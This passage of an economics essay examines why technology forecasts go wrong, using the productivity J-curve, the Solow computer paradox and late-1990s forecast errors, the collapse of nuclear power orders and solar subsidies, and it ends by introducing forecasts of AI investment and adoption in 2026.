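|---|---|---|---|
| The processes work well | 95 | 110 | +35 |
| The processes just pay for themselves | 95 | 103 | 0 |
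| The processes don't work | 95 | 100 | −15 |

Nobody looking at output in year 3 could tell these companies apart. A fourth company, whose processes will work well but take six years to build, would still be at 95 in year 5 and would look worse than the company that failed.

Correcting for mismeasurement doesn't help, because the correction depends on the outcome. In the third company, the five workers produced nothing of value, so the measured fall to 95 was accurate. A statistician who adds back 5 units in year 3 is forecasting that the processes will be worth at least the output given up to build them.

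People who use the J-curve to explain disappointing results often skip this step. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which proposes a way to score firms' potential gains from AI, calls the J-curve the "definitive answer" to the question of where the returns on AI are. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) places AI-assisted programming at the bottom of the J-curve, arguing that companies have the tools but not yet good practices for specifying and checking the work. That may be true, but calling any point the bottom is a forecast that things will improve. MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* describes the decline in the factory study as temporary, although the later growth was only among factories that survived.

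Syverson says that slow measured growth, even if it persists while firms adopt AI widely, doesn't show that AI has no effect, because the statistics understated the gains from earlier technologies, in some cases for well over a decade. He also says it is too early to tell where on the curve AI is. Both points are reasonable, but together they mean that slow growth can't count as evidence against the J-curve for a long time. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2017), Brynjolfsson and colleagues listed the rival explanation, "false hopes", as one of four possible reasons for weak productivity growth, though they thought delays in putting the technology to use were the most important.

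Direct records of hidden spending, like those from Belgium, can show when a poor result is not the start of a J-curve. If firms have bought a technology but spent little on training or reorganization, they have no hidden asset to raise productivity later. These records would also have removed some of the error in past productivity figures, which makes that part of the uncertainty avoidable. They are less useful for firms that spend heavily, because a failed project can cost as much as a successful one.

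Unlike cost records, share prices reflect a judgement about whether the spending will pay off. But that judgement is a forecast, and investors are no better than anyone else at predicting what follows the dip. Using share prices to show that a technology will succeed therefore comes close to assuming that it will.

Changes on the factory floor are more informative. More robots and more half-finished goods suggest that a factory is really changing how it works, while the loss of good management practices suggests that the change is going badly. McElheran and colleagues found both signs, and the loss of management practices accounted for much of the drop in productivity at older factories. Nobody has yet used these signs to predict which factories would recover.

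The most promising test compares early adopters with later ones. If the technology works, the firms that started first should be coming out of the dip while the others are still entering it, so nobody has to wait for the whole economy to turn. The faster growth of early adopters in the factory study fits this, but leaving out the factories that closed can turn a failure into an apparent J. Suppose ten factories each make 100 units and all fall to 95. Two of them then close and the other eight recover to 105. The survivors are 5% above where they began, although the group as a whole now makes 840 units instead of 1,000. (Some of the lost output would reappear wherever the workers went next.)

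*Firms Investing More in AI Experienced Roughly One Additional Percentage Point* (Long, 2026) summarizes a working paper by Tania Babina and colleagues on large American firms from 2018 to 2024. Firms whose share of AI workers grew one standard deviation faster had 7.5 percentage points more TFP growth over the six years and 6.2 points more growth in sales per worker. Existing trends, acquisitions and industry-specific shocks did not explain the difference. About 58% of AI jobs involved building organizational capital, compared with 31% of other jobs. This supports the J-curve's account of where the gains come from, but it also means that some of the 7.5 points may be a return on hidden assets, because standard TFP figures overstate productivity growth once firms are using those assets.

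Syverson made a similar comparison across industries, plotting the change in each industry's contribution to productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25 against the share of its companies using AI. Industries that used more AI tended to improve more, but the relationship was weak enough to be chance. This was largely because of retail, which improved a lot while using little AI. Excluding retail more than doubled the correlation, though he admits that excluding it is risky. Even finding no correlation would have been ambiguous, because heavy adopters should lag during the dip and lead after it, and look like other industries in between.

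A forecaster can at least work out how large the later gain must be to make up for the dip. In the company of 100 workers, three years at 95 lose 15 units, so the processes must add 3 units a year for five years to break even. If the dip lasts ten years, the loss is 50 units, and the processes must add 10 a year over the same five. Anyone who claims a disappointing technology is in its dip should be able to state the loss so far, how big a gain would make up for it, and by when. The paper on the AI Transformation Gap Index does this in part, with costs expected in the first 12 to 18 months and benefits over 24 to 42 months. But it also gives a lag for major technologies that can last 20 to 30 years, which makes disappointing results easy to excuse.

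The curve can take a long time to turn. Software's dip began in the 1990s and had not ended by 2017, and the American gap that Bounfour and colleagues measured was widest in 2019, near the end of their data. The turn in the estimated gap is also a poor sign of success. In the formula, the gap changes sign when spending on a technology starts to grow more slowly than the capital stock, which also happens when companies lose interest in it. Hardware's gap first changed sign after the dot-com crash, when companies cut their spending, changed back as spending recovered, and changed again at the start of the 2008 recession. Because λ/z was assumed to be 10, the same turns would have appeared even if the hidden assets had been worthless.

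## Computers and the slow recognition of faster growth

Solow made his remark about computers and the productivity statistics in the *New York Times Book Review* in July 1987. He had just observed that what everyone felt to be a technological revolution had come with slower productivity growth everywhere. American labour productivity grew 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973, but only 1.1% a year over roughly the next two decades. Economists called the mismatch the Solow paradox and were still arguing about it in the late 1990s. Productivity growth had already picked up by then, but professional forecasters did not recognize the change until about 2000.

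### Explaining the paradox

In *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, Triplett (1998) reviewed seven explanations for why computers had not visibly raised productivity growth. The simplest was that computers were still too small a part of the economy to matter. They made up at most about 2% of the capital stock, so even very fast growth in computing added only about 0.2 percentage points a year to output growth.

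Some economists blamed the statistics. More than 70% of private investment in computers went into trade, finance and other services, where output is hard to measure. When a bank installs cash machines, for example, it usually doesn't charge customers for the convenience, so statisticians count no extra output. Triplett thought such errors hid some of the computer's contribution but could not explain the slowdown, because the slowdown was abrupt and any increase in measurement error must have been gradual.

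Some economists suspected that computers were less useful than people thought. In 1998 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that companies abandoned 42% of their information technology projects. Triplett pointed out that this evidence could support opposite forecasts. Companies that had wasted their computers so far might gain a great deal by learning to use them, or they might have bought too many.

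David's comparison of computers with electricity implied that the gains would come after a long wait. Triplett doubted the comparison, because the price of computing power had fallen more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years, while electricity prices began to fall only in the industry's fourth decade. Factory owners also kept their steam engines and water wheels for decades, while offices quickly threw out their mechanical calculators. Companies would have computerized their most valuable tasks first, so each new use was probably worth less than the last.

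Triplett also answered people who thought there were too many new products for productivity growth to be slow. The number of new products has to keep rising just to keep the growth rate steady. An average grocery store stocked 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994, so the range quadrupled in the first 24 years but only doubled in the next 22.

When Triplett's paper appeared in May 1998, the acceleration was about three years old. Krane (2003) cites two estimates that about half of it came from workers having more and better equipment, mostly information technology. The argument that computers were too small a part of the economy to matter described the 1980s well, but it stopped holding once companies bought enough of them. Computers did raise productivity after a long delay, as David had suggested.

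### Forecasts from 1995 to 2004

Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, collected the long-run forecasts of labour productivity growth published at the start of each year by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the president's Council of Economic Advisers, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey of private forecasters.

| Early in | CBO | Council of Economic Advisers | Private forecasters (average) |
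|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 1996 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 1998 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2002 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 2003 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 2004 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.6% |

The forecasts fell slightly just as growth in output per hour was speeding up, then rose sharply in 2000. Anderson and Kliesen note in *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (2011) that the Council's early 1996 forecast, which ran to the end of 2002, extended recent experience, as growth had averaged 1.4% a year from 1973 to 1995. According to figures published in 2004, growth averaged about 2.7% a year from 1996 to 2002, so output per hour ended the period about 11% higher than the Council had expected.

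Forecasts of growth in total output were also too low. Krane compared five forecasters: the CBO, the president's administration, the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee and two panels of private economists. Each made a forecast at the start of every year from 1996 to 1999, and all twenty were too low, by between 0.9 and 2.4 percentage points. Between 1980 and 1995, none of the five had made four errors in a row in the same direction, but on average each had made three in a row about twice. The three misses in a row by the end of 1998 were therefore not unprecedented.

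Krane found that the forecasters treated each miss as a temporary shock. In the first half of 1996, output grew 1.1 points faster (at an annual rate) than one of the private panels had expected, but the panel raised its forecast for the second half by only 0.1 points. Forecasters normally adjusted their forecasts for the next few months to fit the news and kept later ones close to their estimate of long-run growth, which barely moved until late 1999.

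Forecasters raised their long-run forecasts of output growth from about 2.4% a year to about 3%, and raised most of them again in early 2001. The economy had begun to falter in the second half of 2000, and a recession started in March 2001. The five forecasts made in early 2001 were for growth of 2.3 to 3.2% that year, but the economy grew by about 0.5%.

Output per hour grew at an annual rate of about 4% from the start of the recession to the autumn of 2002, so the recession did not show that the higher long-run forecasts were wrong. The CBO cut its long-run forecast of productivity growth from 2.7% to 2.2% in early 2002, but productivity grew by more than 4% in both 2002 and 2003.

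The slowdown of the 1970s took about as long to recognize. In 1970 the Council of Economic Advisers forecast productivity growth of 2.8% a year. It lowered that forecast to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. The CBO's review of its own record (CBO 2002) describes the late 1990s as the reverse of the late 1970s, when forecasters kept expecting the faster growth of the 1950s and 1960s to return. The CBO's five-year forecasts of output from the late 1970s were too high by about two points a year, though it presented them as goals at the time and left out recessions. Its forecasts from 1992 to 1996 were too low by more than one point a year.

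### The updating rule

Productivity growth varies so much from year to year that a single good year says little about trend growth, the lasting rate beneath the fluctuations. Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule describes how forecasters dealt with this:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest growth − old estimate)

The term in brackets is the amount by which the latest year's growth differed from the forecaster's estimate of the trend. The forecaster adds 11.5% of this difference to the estimate and treats the rest as noise.

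Suppose a forecaster thinks trend growth is 1.5%, and it then rises permanently to 3%. Suppose also that there is no noise, so growth is exactly 3% every year. The first surprise is 1.5 points, and the estimate rises by 0.17 points, to 1.67%. The next surprise is only 1.33 points, so the estimate rises by 0.15 points. Each year the forecaster closes 11.5% of the remaining gap, so 0.885ⁿ of the original gap is left after n years. The forecaster has recognized 46% of the change after 5 years and 71% after 10, when the estimates are 2.2% and 2.6%. Recognizing 90% would take almost 19 years.

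A forecaster who added a larger share of each surprise to the trend estimate would recognize faster growth sooner, but would also react more to noise. If annual growth typically differs from a constant trend by 1.5 points, and the forecaster adds a share g of each surprise, the typical error in the trend estimate is 1.5 × √(g/(2 − g)). Edge and colleagues tried shares of 0.078 and 0.219 as well as 0.115, and the table adds 0.5 for comparison.

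| Share of each surprise added | Change recognized after 5 years | After 10 years | Typical error if the trend has not changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.078 | 33% | 56% | 0.3 points |
| 0.115 | 46% | 71% | 0.4 points |
| 0.219 | 71% | 92% | 0.5 points |
| 0.5 | 97% | 99.9% | 0.9 points |

A forecaster who revised the trend estimate each year by half the gap between that year's growth and the previous estimate would catch a real change quickly, but would often report changes that had not happened. In the figures published in early 1996, productivity grew 3.2% in 1992 and 0.2% in 1993. Starting from an estimate of 1.2%, this forecaster would have raised it to 2.2% after the first year and lowered it back to 1.2% after the second. With a share of 0.115 instead of 0.5, the estimate would have gone from 1.2% to 1.4% and then to 1.3%.

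The best share depends on how much the trend moves. If yearly noise is typically 1.5 points, the best share is 0.115 when the trend typically moves by about 0.2 points a year. The data provide little evidence on whether it does. In one study that Edge and colleagues cite, the 90% range for the best share included zero, which would mean the trend never moves. Forecasters in 1996 therefore had no reliable way to know whether they were learning too slowly.

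The rule matched the published forecasts closely. Using only the figures available at each date, it reproduced the dips in the private forecasts in 1997 and 2002 and the rises in 1998, 2003 and 2004. With a share of 0.219, it would have put the trend at 0.8% in 1997 and 3.2% in 2004, a far larger change than in any published forecast. The forecasters used many different methods, but their combined estimates of the trend were little different from an average of past growth.

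When many methods do no better than a crude rule, the uncertainty may be structural, but these methods were not independent, since the CBO looks at other people's forecasts when it makes its own. The rule also assumes that the trend drifts a little every year. Edge and colleagues mention a study that found strong evidence of just two speeds, slow and fast. Someone who believed that in 1997 could have switched their forecast from slow to fast after a few good years instead of raising it gradually. But that study dates from 2003, and its evidence came from data that included the acceleration.

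### Figures that changed later

The forecasters also relied on figures that turned out to be wrong. This table shows productivity growth as first published and as estimated in early 2004.

| Year | First published | Published in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 1996 | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| 1997 | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| 1998 | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| 1999 | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 4.4% | 2.8% |

In January 1997 the latest figures seemed to show two years of unusually weak growth, so forecasters had good reason to lower their estimates. Four years later the CBO raised its forecast to 2.7% just after the government reported growth of 4.4%. The government later cut that figure by more than a third.

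Bad data caused roughly half of the updating rule's error in early 1997, measured against average growth of about 2.4% from 1996 to 2000. The rule put the trend at 1.0% using the figures available then, which was 1.4 points too low, and at 1.7% using the figures published in 2004. The other half of the error came from learning slowly and would have remained even with perfect figures.

Part of the jump in forecasts in early 2000 came from a change in how the government measured output. In late 1999 it began to count business spending on software, a form of intangible investment, as investment in GDP. The Council of Economic Advisers estimated that this and other changes in method raised measured output growth by 0.4 percentage points a year for 1987–94 but only 0.2 points for 1995–98, so growth looked higher in both periods but the acceleration looked smaller. Private forecasters in the Philadelphia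 survey said the revision had raised their long-run growth estimates by about 0.2 points on average, compared with a total rise of 0.7 points in their productivity forecast that winter.

### The debate inside the Federal Reserve

The productivity trend mattered to the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, the FOMC, because faster productivity growth would let the economy expand quickly without pushing up inflation, and the committee could then leave interest rates alone. Anderson and Kliesen followed the committee's debate through the verbatim transcripts of its meetings.

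Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan raised the possibility of a faster growth trend in December 1992. A group of manufacturers had recently told him over breakfast that their restructuring had only just begun, and he thought new software was finally letting companies make use of their computers. The Fed's staff put the trend at little more than 1%. A few months earlier David Stockton, a staff economist, had reminded Greenspan that many people had made the same mistake in the early 1980s, taking a rebound from recession for a faster trend.

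In December 1995 Greenspan made the case again, citing David's work on electricity. He said he could not find the change in the productivity figures, mainly because "the data are lousy", and expected it to take five to ten years to know whether he was right. In 1996 he had two economists, Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman, examine the figures industry by industry. The figures showed productivity in unincorporated service businesses falling by about half a percent a year for two decades, which few people believed. Greenspan used the study against colleagues who wanted to raise interest rates. The staff raised their estimate of the trend to 1.5% in May 1998, and later revisions brought the data closer to Greenspan's view.

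Greenspan's success makes anecdotes look like better evidence than they were. He first suggested, three years too early, that the trend had changed. In the 2004 figures, productivity grew by an average of only 0.8% a year from 1993 to 1995, so anyone who had raised a forecast after that breakfast would have been badly wrong until 1996. Executives who tell a central banker about their restructuring are also likely to be the ones for whom it is going well. The Corrado–Slifman study suggested that the statistics had understated productivity growth for twenty years, which doesn't mean that growth had recently sped up.

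Some better evidence was available at the time. Greenspan noticed that profits were rising strongly, which is hard to explain without faster productivity growth when wages are rising and prices are not. The government measures the economy both by adding up what people produce and by adding up what they earn. The two totals should be equal, but from 1997 to 2000 income exceeded output by a growing amount. In March 1998 the staff's research director told the committee that the gap might mean the output figures were wrong. According to the CBO, forecasters who assumed the error was in the income figures would have been more likely to underestimate income. Some of the forecasting error was therefore avoidable, though nobody could yet be sure which total was right.

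Studies of individual companies had also found large gains. Brynjolfsson and Hitt estimated that computers in several hundred large firms earned a return of about 50% a year after depreciation between 1987 and 1991, and they presented the work at the Federal Reserve. Anderson and Kliesen found that the committee rarely discussed research of this kind. Such research would not have settled the question anyway. Triplett reports that there were still so few computers that even unusually high returns would have raised their contribution to growth only from 0.2 percentage points a year to between 0.3 and 0.4.

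### The slowdown after 2004

By the mid-2000s forecasters had accepted the faster trend. According to CBO, TFP growth averaged 0.8% a year from 1973 to 1994 and 1.3% from 1994 to 1999, then sped up again after the 2001 recession. CBO recognized that its long-run projections depended on whether the increase was permanent. In early 2005 the administration expected productivity growth to slow from its "torrid pace" but stay strong over the next decade (*Analytical Perspectives*, a volume of the president's budget). In the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2006), private forecasters' average prediction for productivity growth over the next ten years was 2.50% a year in early 2005 and 2.44% in early 2006.

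Productivity in American businesses grew about 3.2% a year from 1995 to 2004 and about 1.3% a year from 2004 to 2015. Forecasters in 2005 had expected 2.5%. Ten years of growth at 1.3% instead leaves output per hour about 11% lower than they expected, so they overestimated productivity by about as much as the Council had underestimated it in 1996. Fernald's *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (2014) found that the slowdown began before the recession of 2007–09, so the recession can't have caused it. The slowdown was concentrated in industries that make information technology or use it heavily.

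The updating rule gives much the same result. Suppose trend growth is 1.5%, rises to 3% for nine years and then falls back to 1.5%. A forecaster who follows the rule reaches their highest estimate of the trend, 2.5%, at the end of the nine years, just as growth is about to halve. Five years later the estimate is still 2.0%. Although the forecaster uses all the data, their estimates are too low throughout the boom and too high for at least five years afterwards.

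Some economists had noticed by 2007 that total factor productivity growth was slowing, but most forecasters took longer. During the recovery from the recession, private forecasters regularly overestimated output growth and underestimated how fast unemployment would fall. They would make both errors if they overestimated how much people were producing per hour.

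## When investors and governments change the course

Forecasters in the late 1990s were slow to recognize a change that had already happened, but those who forecast nuclear power in the early 1970s faced an outcome that depended on decisions utilities, investors, courts and voters had not yet made. Such decisions especially affect a technology partway through its spread, when it is big enough for people to fight over but most of it has not been built.

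### Why the middle is exposed

In the bakery town, the council ignores mixers while only four bakeries own one. When forty mixers are running before dawn, the neighbours complain about the noise. Suppose each mixer adds one percentage point to the chance that the council bans new ones.

| Mixers in the town | Chance of a ban | Sales a ban would prevent | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 76 | 3 |
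| 40 | 40% | 40 | 16 |
| 76 | 76% | 4 | 3 |

In logistic curve notation, the expected loss is proportional to N × (K − N), the same product that makes a delay matter most at the midpoint. The calculation assumes that a ban lets bakers keep using the mixers they already own, but governments sometimes shut down existing equipment too. Gielecki and Hewlett, in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, mention a 1989 referendum in California that closed the Rancho Seco nuclear plant, partly because it had run so little of the time.

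Technologies that take years to build also need a great deal of money while they are growing. World nuclear output grew 24% a year in the 1970s, according to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. An industry growing that fast needs 8.6 times its present capacity in ten years. If reactors take ten years to plan and build, it must have 7.6 gigawatts in progress for every gigawatt already running. (A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt.)

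The US Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) counts 217 gigawatts of reactors that American utilities had ordered and not cancelled by the end of 1974. Only 30 gigawatts of these had operating licences. The utilities still needed permits or money for most of the rest, and could still cancel them.

### The forecasts for 2000

Soon after oil prices quadrupled, Goodman and Krymm reviewed nuclear power forecasts for the IAEA's bulletin in *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*. They expected nuclear fuel to cost no more than 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 1.6 cents for oil. At those prices, a nuclear plant running 65% of the time would save about $70 a year per kilowatt of capacity and recover its extra building cost within four years. On cost alone, nuclear power should have reached about 60% of the world's generating capacity.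 Goodman and Krymm thought that finance, licensing and public attitudes would hold it back, so their main forecast for 2000 was 40%.

The table sets their figures beside those of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated reactors.

| Forecast for 2000 | Gigawatts expected | Actual gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1972, United States | 825–1,500 | 98 |
| AEC, 1974, United States | 850–1,400 | 98 |
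| AEC, 1974, world | 2,450–3,950 | 351 |
| IAEA, 1974, world | 3,600, at most 5,300 | 351 |

The American total comes from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences and the world total from the IAEA, which counted 438 reactors at the end of 2000. Even the lowest forecasts were seven to eight times too high.

The IAEA's main forecast was about ten times too high, for two reasons of roughly equal size. Goodman and Krymm expected nuclear plants to supply more than half of the world's electricity in 2000, but the actual share was about 16%, so they overestimated it at least threefold. Most of the remaining factor of three arose because the world used far less electricity than they had assumed.

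Goodman and Krymm's forecast for 1980, only five years ahead, was probably about twice the true figure. They expected 255 gigawatts of nuclear capacity. Reactors generated 692 terawatt-hours that year, which takes about 113 gigawatts if they run 70% of the time, as Goodman and Krymm assumed.

They knew that dates were hard to predict, and showed that forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 1980 had risen from 40 gigawatts in 1962 to 151 in 1971, then fallen to 102 by 1974. But they contrasted this uncertainty with "the certainty that nuclear power will play a decisive role" in the world's energy supply, and expected it to produce most of the world's electricity by 2000 despite delays and setbacks. They treated the setbacks as delays, which move the midpoint, but many were cancellations, which lower the ceiling. Their confidence about the endpoint proved as misplaced as any of the dated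 forecasts.

### Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

By the end of 1982, utilities had cancelled 100 of the 251 reactors they had ordered since 1953, after spending about $10 billion on the cancelled ones. The Energy Information Administration collected the reasons for the cancellations from the utilities and from the decisions of state regulators.

| Reason | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | 52 |
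| Trouble raising money | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 38 |
| Other kinds of plant had become cheaper | 18 |
| The state refused permission | 6 |

Most cancellations had more than one reason, so the counts can't show which mattered most. Utilities may also have preferred to blame falling demand or regulators instead of their own planning.

Small changes in expected demand growth have large effects on construction. Before 1973, utilities expected their peak load to grow by about 7% a year, so a utility with 10 gigawatts of capacity would need 9.7 more within ten years. At 3% growth it would need only 3.4 more, which cuts the building programme by about two thirds even though demand still rises every year.

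Slower demand reduced the need for every kind of power station, but utilities cancelled only 39 coal, oil and gas units in the same period. This comparison is rough because it doesn't account for how many such units they had ordered. Still, nuclear plants cost more and took longer to build, so high interest rates and uncertain demand affected them more. Investor-owned utilities were already raising over half of their new capital from outside, up from 30% in the early 1960s, and many of their shares traded below book value.

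Regulation made the delays longer and the plants more expensive. Licensing largely stopped for 17 months, until May 1972, after a court ruling on the environmental review of a plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5* quotes the AEC as saying that applications for 97 reactors were waiting at the start of 1972. In the EIA's view, regulation alone was not enough to justify cancelling a plant, but it could make a coal plant cheaper by comparison or leave a utility unable to finance the nuclear one.

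Local opposition may also have raised costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. The coal result makes it less likely that those states were simply expensive places to build, though the study describes its evidence as suggestive.

Utilities stopped ordering reactors before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Accidents are the most familiar explanation for the decline in orders, but they came too late to have caused it. Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974, only 4 in 1975 and none after 1978. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities postponed about half of all their nuclear projects in the second half of 1974 alone, because of worsening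 finances and lower demand forecasts. Fifty-two of the 100 cancellations also came before 1979.

The accident did make things worse for the reactors still under construction. Regulators issued no operating licences for ten months and then required plants to have approved evacuation plans. By 1984 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described nuclear power as "an option that no electric utility would seriously consider". One utility had put off finishing a plant that was 60% complete and had already cost $2.1 billion.

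Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, give more weight to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union. They find that growth in the number of nuclear plants fell immediately and permanently after it, mainly in democracies. In the United States, campaign money from fossil-fuel companies became strongly associated with votes against nuclear power only after the accident. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power.

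This is good evidence that nuclear power's competitors made use of the accident, but weaker evidence that the accident stopped the growth. Reactors that opened in the early 1980s had been ordered about a decade earlier. The number of new American plants would have fallen in the late 1980s even without Chernobyl, because utilities had almost stopped ordering them in 1975.

### Nuclear power in the Oxford back-test

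Wagenvoort classes nuclear power as a case of "exogenous disruptions", shocks from outside the process that an S-curve describes. On this account, each major accident reset the technology's course. The thesis's forecast from 1974 was far too high, but the true figure for 2024 still fell near the bottom of its 95% range. The method could not predict accidents or new rules, but its range covered the outcome because it allowed for a very wide spread of ceilings.

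The description fits the accidents better than the cancellations. The oil embargo that slowed electricity demand came from outside the industry, but the heavy borrowing and the queue for licences resulted from the industry's own rapid growth. A forecaster could reasonably expect similar problems in any industry that tries to build seven times its existing capacity at once.

World nuclear output grew rapidly throughout the 1970s, while American orders had collapsed by 1975. Someone forecasting American capacity in 1976 could have seen the slowdown in the order book years before it appeared in the output figures, so at least some of the error in later forecasts was avoidable.

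The S-curve method did better than the specialists. Goodman and Krymm expected 3,600 gigawatts in 2000, which would produce about 22,000 terawatt-hours a year if it ran 70% of the time. Wagenvoort's median forecast from 1974 was half that for 2024. But the method relies on patterns from 120 technologies, many of which spread after 1974, so nobody could have used it in this form at the time.

### How policy sped up solar power

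The National Research Council's *Meeting Global Challenges* (2012) describes Germany, and then briefly Spain and Italy, as major causes of growing world demand for solar panels. Because they expected a future market, private investors put money into solar companies, including the American manufacturer First Solar.

China's solar industry began by making panels for export, with support from local governments. IGCC's *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China* recounts that after the financial crisis, many European governments withdrew their subsidies, and Beijing then created a domestic market to save the industry. China's share of world solar cell production rose from 14% in 2006 to 60% in 2013, according to ITIF (2020), an American think tank.

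*Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of this growth Chinese city governments caused. It identifies 78 solar subsidy policies and compares the cities that adopted them with similar cities that never did. Patenting rose by 64% on average in the subsidizing cities. Some of that increase could have come at the expense of other cities, so the paper also models trade and competition between cities. In the model, the subsidies accounted for 38% of the industry's revenue growth and half of the fall in solar prices. These two figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the comparison between cities is fairly strong evidence that the policies mattered. The comparison leaves out the effect of European subsidies, which had created much of the demand for Chinese panels.

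Governments changed the course of solar power long before the middle of its S-curve. In 2010 it supplied only 0.04% of the world's useful energy. Subsidies are most affordable at that early stage. A subsidy of $1 per watt costs $1 billion for one gigawatt of panels, but $217 billion for the 217 gigawatts that China installed in 2023. Opponents also have little reason to organize against a technology that hardly anyone uses. The middle of a transition is therefore more likely to be affected by opposition and shortages of finance than by government help.

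Decisions of this kind can even determine which stage a technology is at. In 1975 the world had 92 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, which was under 3% of what the IAEA expected for 2000 but 26% of what the world actually had by then. Nuclear power was further along its growth curve than the forecast implied because the ceiling on its growth was about to fall.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

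A published forecast can influence investors and governments. Suppose 30 bakeries will each buy a mixer whatever the forecast, and the power company lays enough cable to add one mixer for every two forecast. The final number is then 30 + F/2, where F is the forecast. Suppose instead that the council subsidizes mixers but cuts its grants when the forecast suggests they will sell well anyway, so the final number is 75 − F/4.

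| Forecast | Result if the power company responds | Result if the council responds |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 65 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 70 | 55 |

In both cases only a forecast of 60 comes true, and a forecaster who knew how people would respond could calculate that number. Investment makes a poor forecast look better, since a forecast of 80 misses by 10 instead of 20. Complacency makes the same forecast look worse, because it misses by 25. If the power company laid cable for exactly the number of mixers in the forecast, and that number of bakeries bought them, any forecast up to 80 would come true, so no method could identify the right one in advance.

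France provides an example of the effect on investment. A 1973 report forecast that the country would use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but France used only about 430. The report was decisive in launching the Messmer programme, a large expansion of nuclear power named after the prime minister. Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear power, notes that demand was clearly falling short of the forecast by the end of the 1970s, but France kept building at the pace the forecast implied. The forecast helped to get power stations built but did not create the demand for them, and France had too much capacity for years. The forecast's effect is hard to separate from that of the 1973 oil crisis, which also gave France a strong reason to build reactors.

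According to EIA, American utilities planned just as ambitiously based on their own demand forecasts, but then cancelled many of the plants. The two countries made a similar forecasting mistake but ended up with very different amounts of nuclear power relative to their size.

Complacency caused by forecasts is harder to document. Wagenvoort suggests that a forecast of rapid solar growth could reinforce itself by raising expectations, but also warns that the growth depends on governments keeping up their efforts. A government that stopped its efforts because of the forecast would make the forecast less accurate.

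### Forecasts conditional on policy

Forecasters can avoid predicting policy by saying what would happen under a particular policy. Goodman and Krymm did this in their maximum case, which assumed that all the obstacles specific to nuclear power would disappear within ten years. Nuclear power would then reach 60% of capacity and, on their figures, more than 80% of electricity. They thought France and Japan were likely to meet these conditions. France came closest, getting about three quarters of its electricity from nuclear power in 2000.

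The forecast of nuclear power's share was quite good for a country that adopted the policy. But a conditional forecast removes only the uncertainty about the conditions it specifies, and this one would not have given the right number of reactors because French demand was much lower than expected.

Conditional forecasts are most useful to whoever controls the policy. A French minister deciding in 1973 whether to build the reactors needed to know what would follow. An American utility in 1980 also needed to know how likely each decision by its state regulators was, because it did not control them. The more conditions a forecast has, the less likely it is that all of them will hold. If it depends on three independent conditions that each have an 80% chance of holding, there is only about a 51% chance that all three will hold.

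Policy also responds to the technology's progress, so a forecast that holds policy fixed for 25 years may describe a future that could not happen. Cost overruns make regulators less willing to approve the next plant, and a cheap, popular technology attracts more support.

The exact decisions were structural uncertainty in 1974, since no data then available could have shown how a regulator would rule six years later. But the chance that some of them would go against nuclear power was foreseeable. Goodman and Krymm had listed finance, licensing and public opposition as constraints, and American utilities had already postponed half of their projects. Yet Goodman and Krymm published only a likely case and a maximum case, and in neither did those constraints stop most of the programme. They used the forecasts to argue that the world would need new uranium enrichment plants by the early 1980s and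 that planners had to decide on them soon.

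## Forecasts of AI's economic effects in 2026

Technology companies are building data centres based on forecasts, much as utilities ordered reactors in the early 1970s. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a paper that puts capital spending by the five largest cloud companies at roughly $380 billion in 2025, $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. The 2027 figure would be about 19% of all private fixed investment in the United States. Economists looking at the same evidence disagree widely about what this spending will achieve. Two well-known forecasts of how much AI will raise productivity over ten years use the same formula but differ by a factor of ten.

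### Adoption, surveys and productivity figures

Many businesses now use AI, but most use it lightly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that 56.1% of the businesses in an index kept by Ramp, a corporate card issuer, paid for AI in August 2026, up only 0.4 percentage points from the month before. The index counts a firm with one subscription the same as a firm that relies heavily on AI. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that most American firms use AI either not very intensively or not at all.

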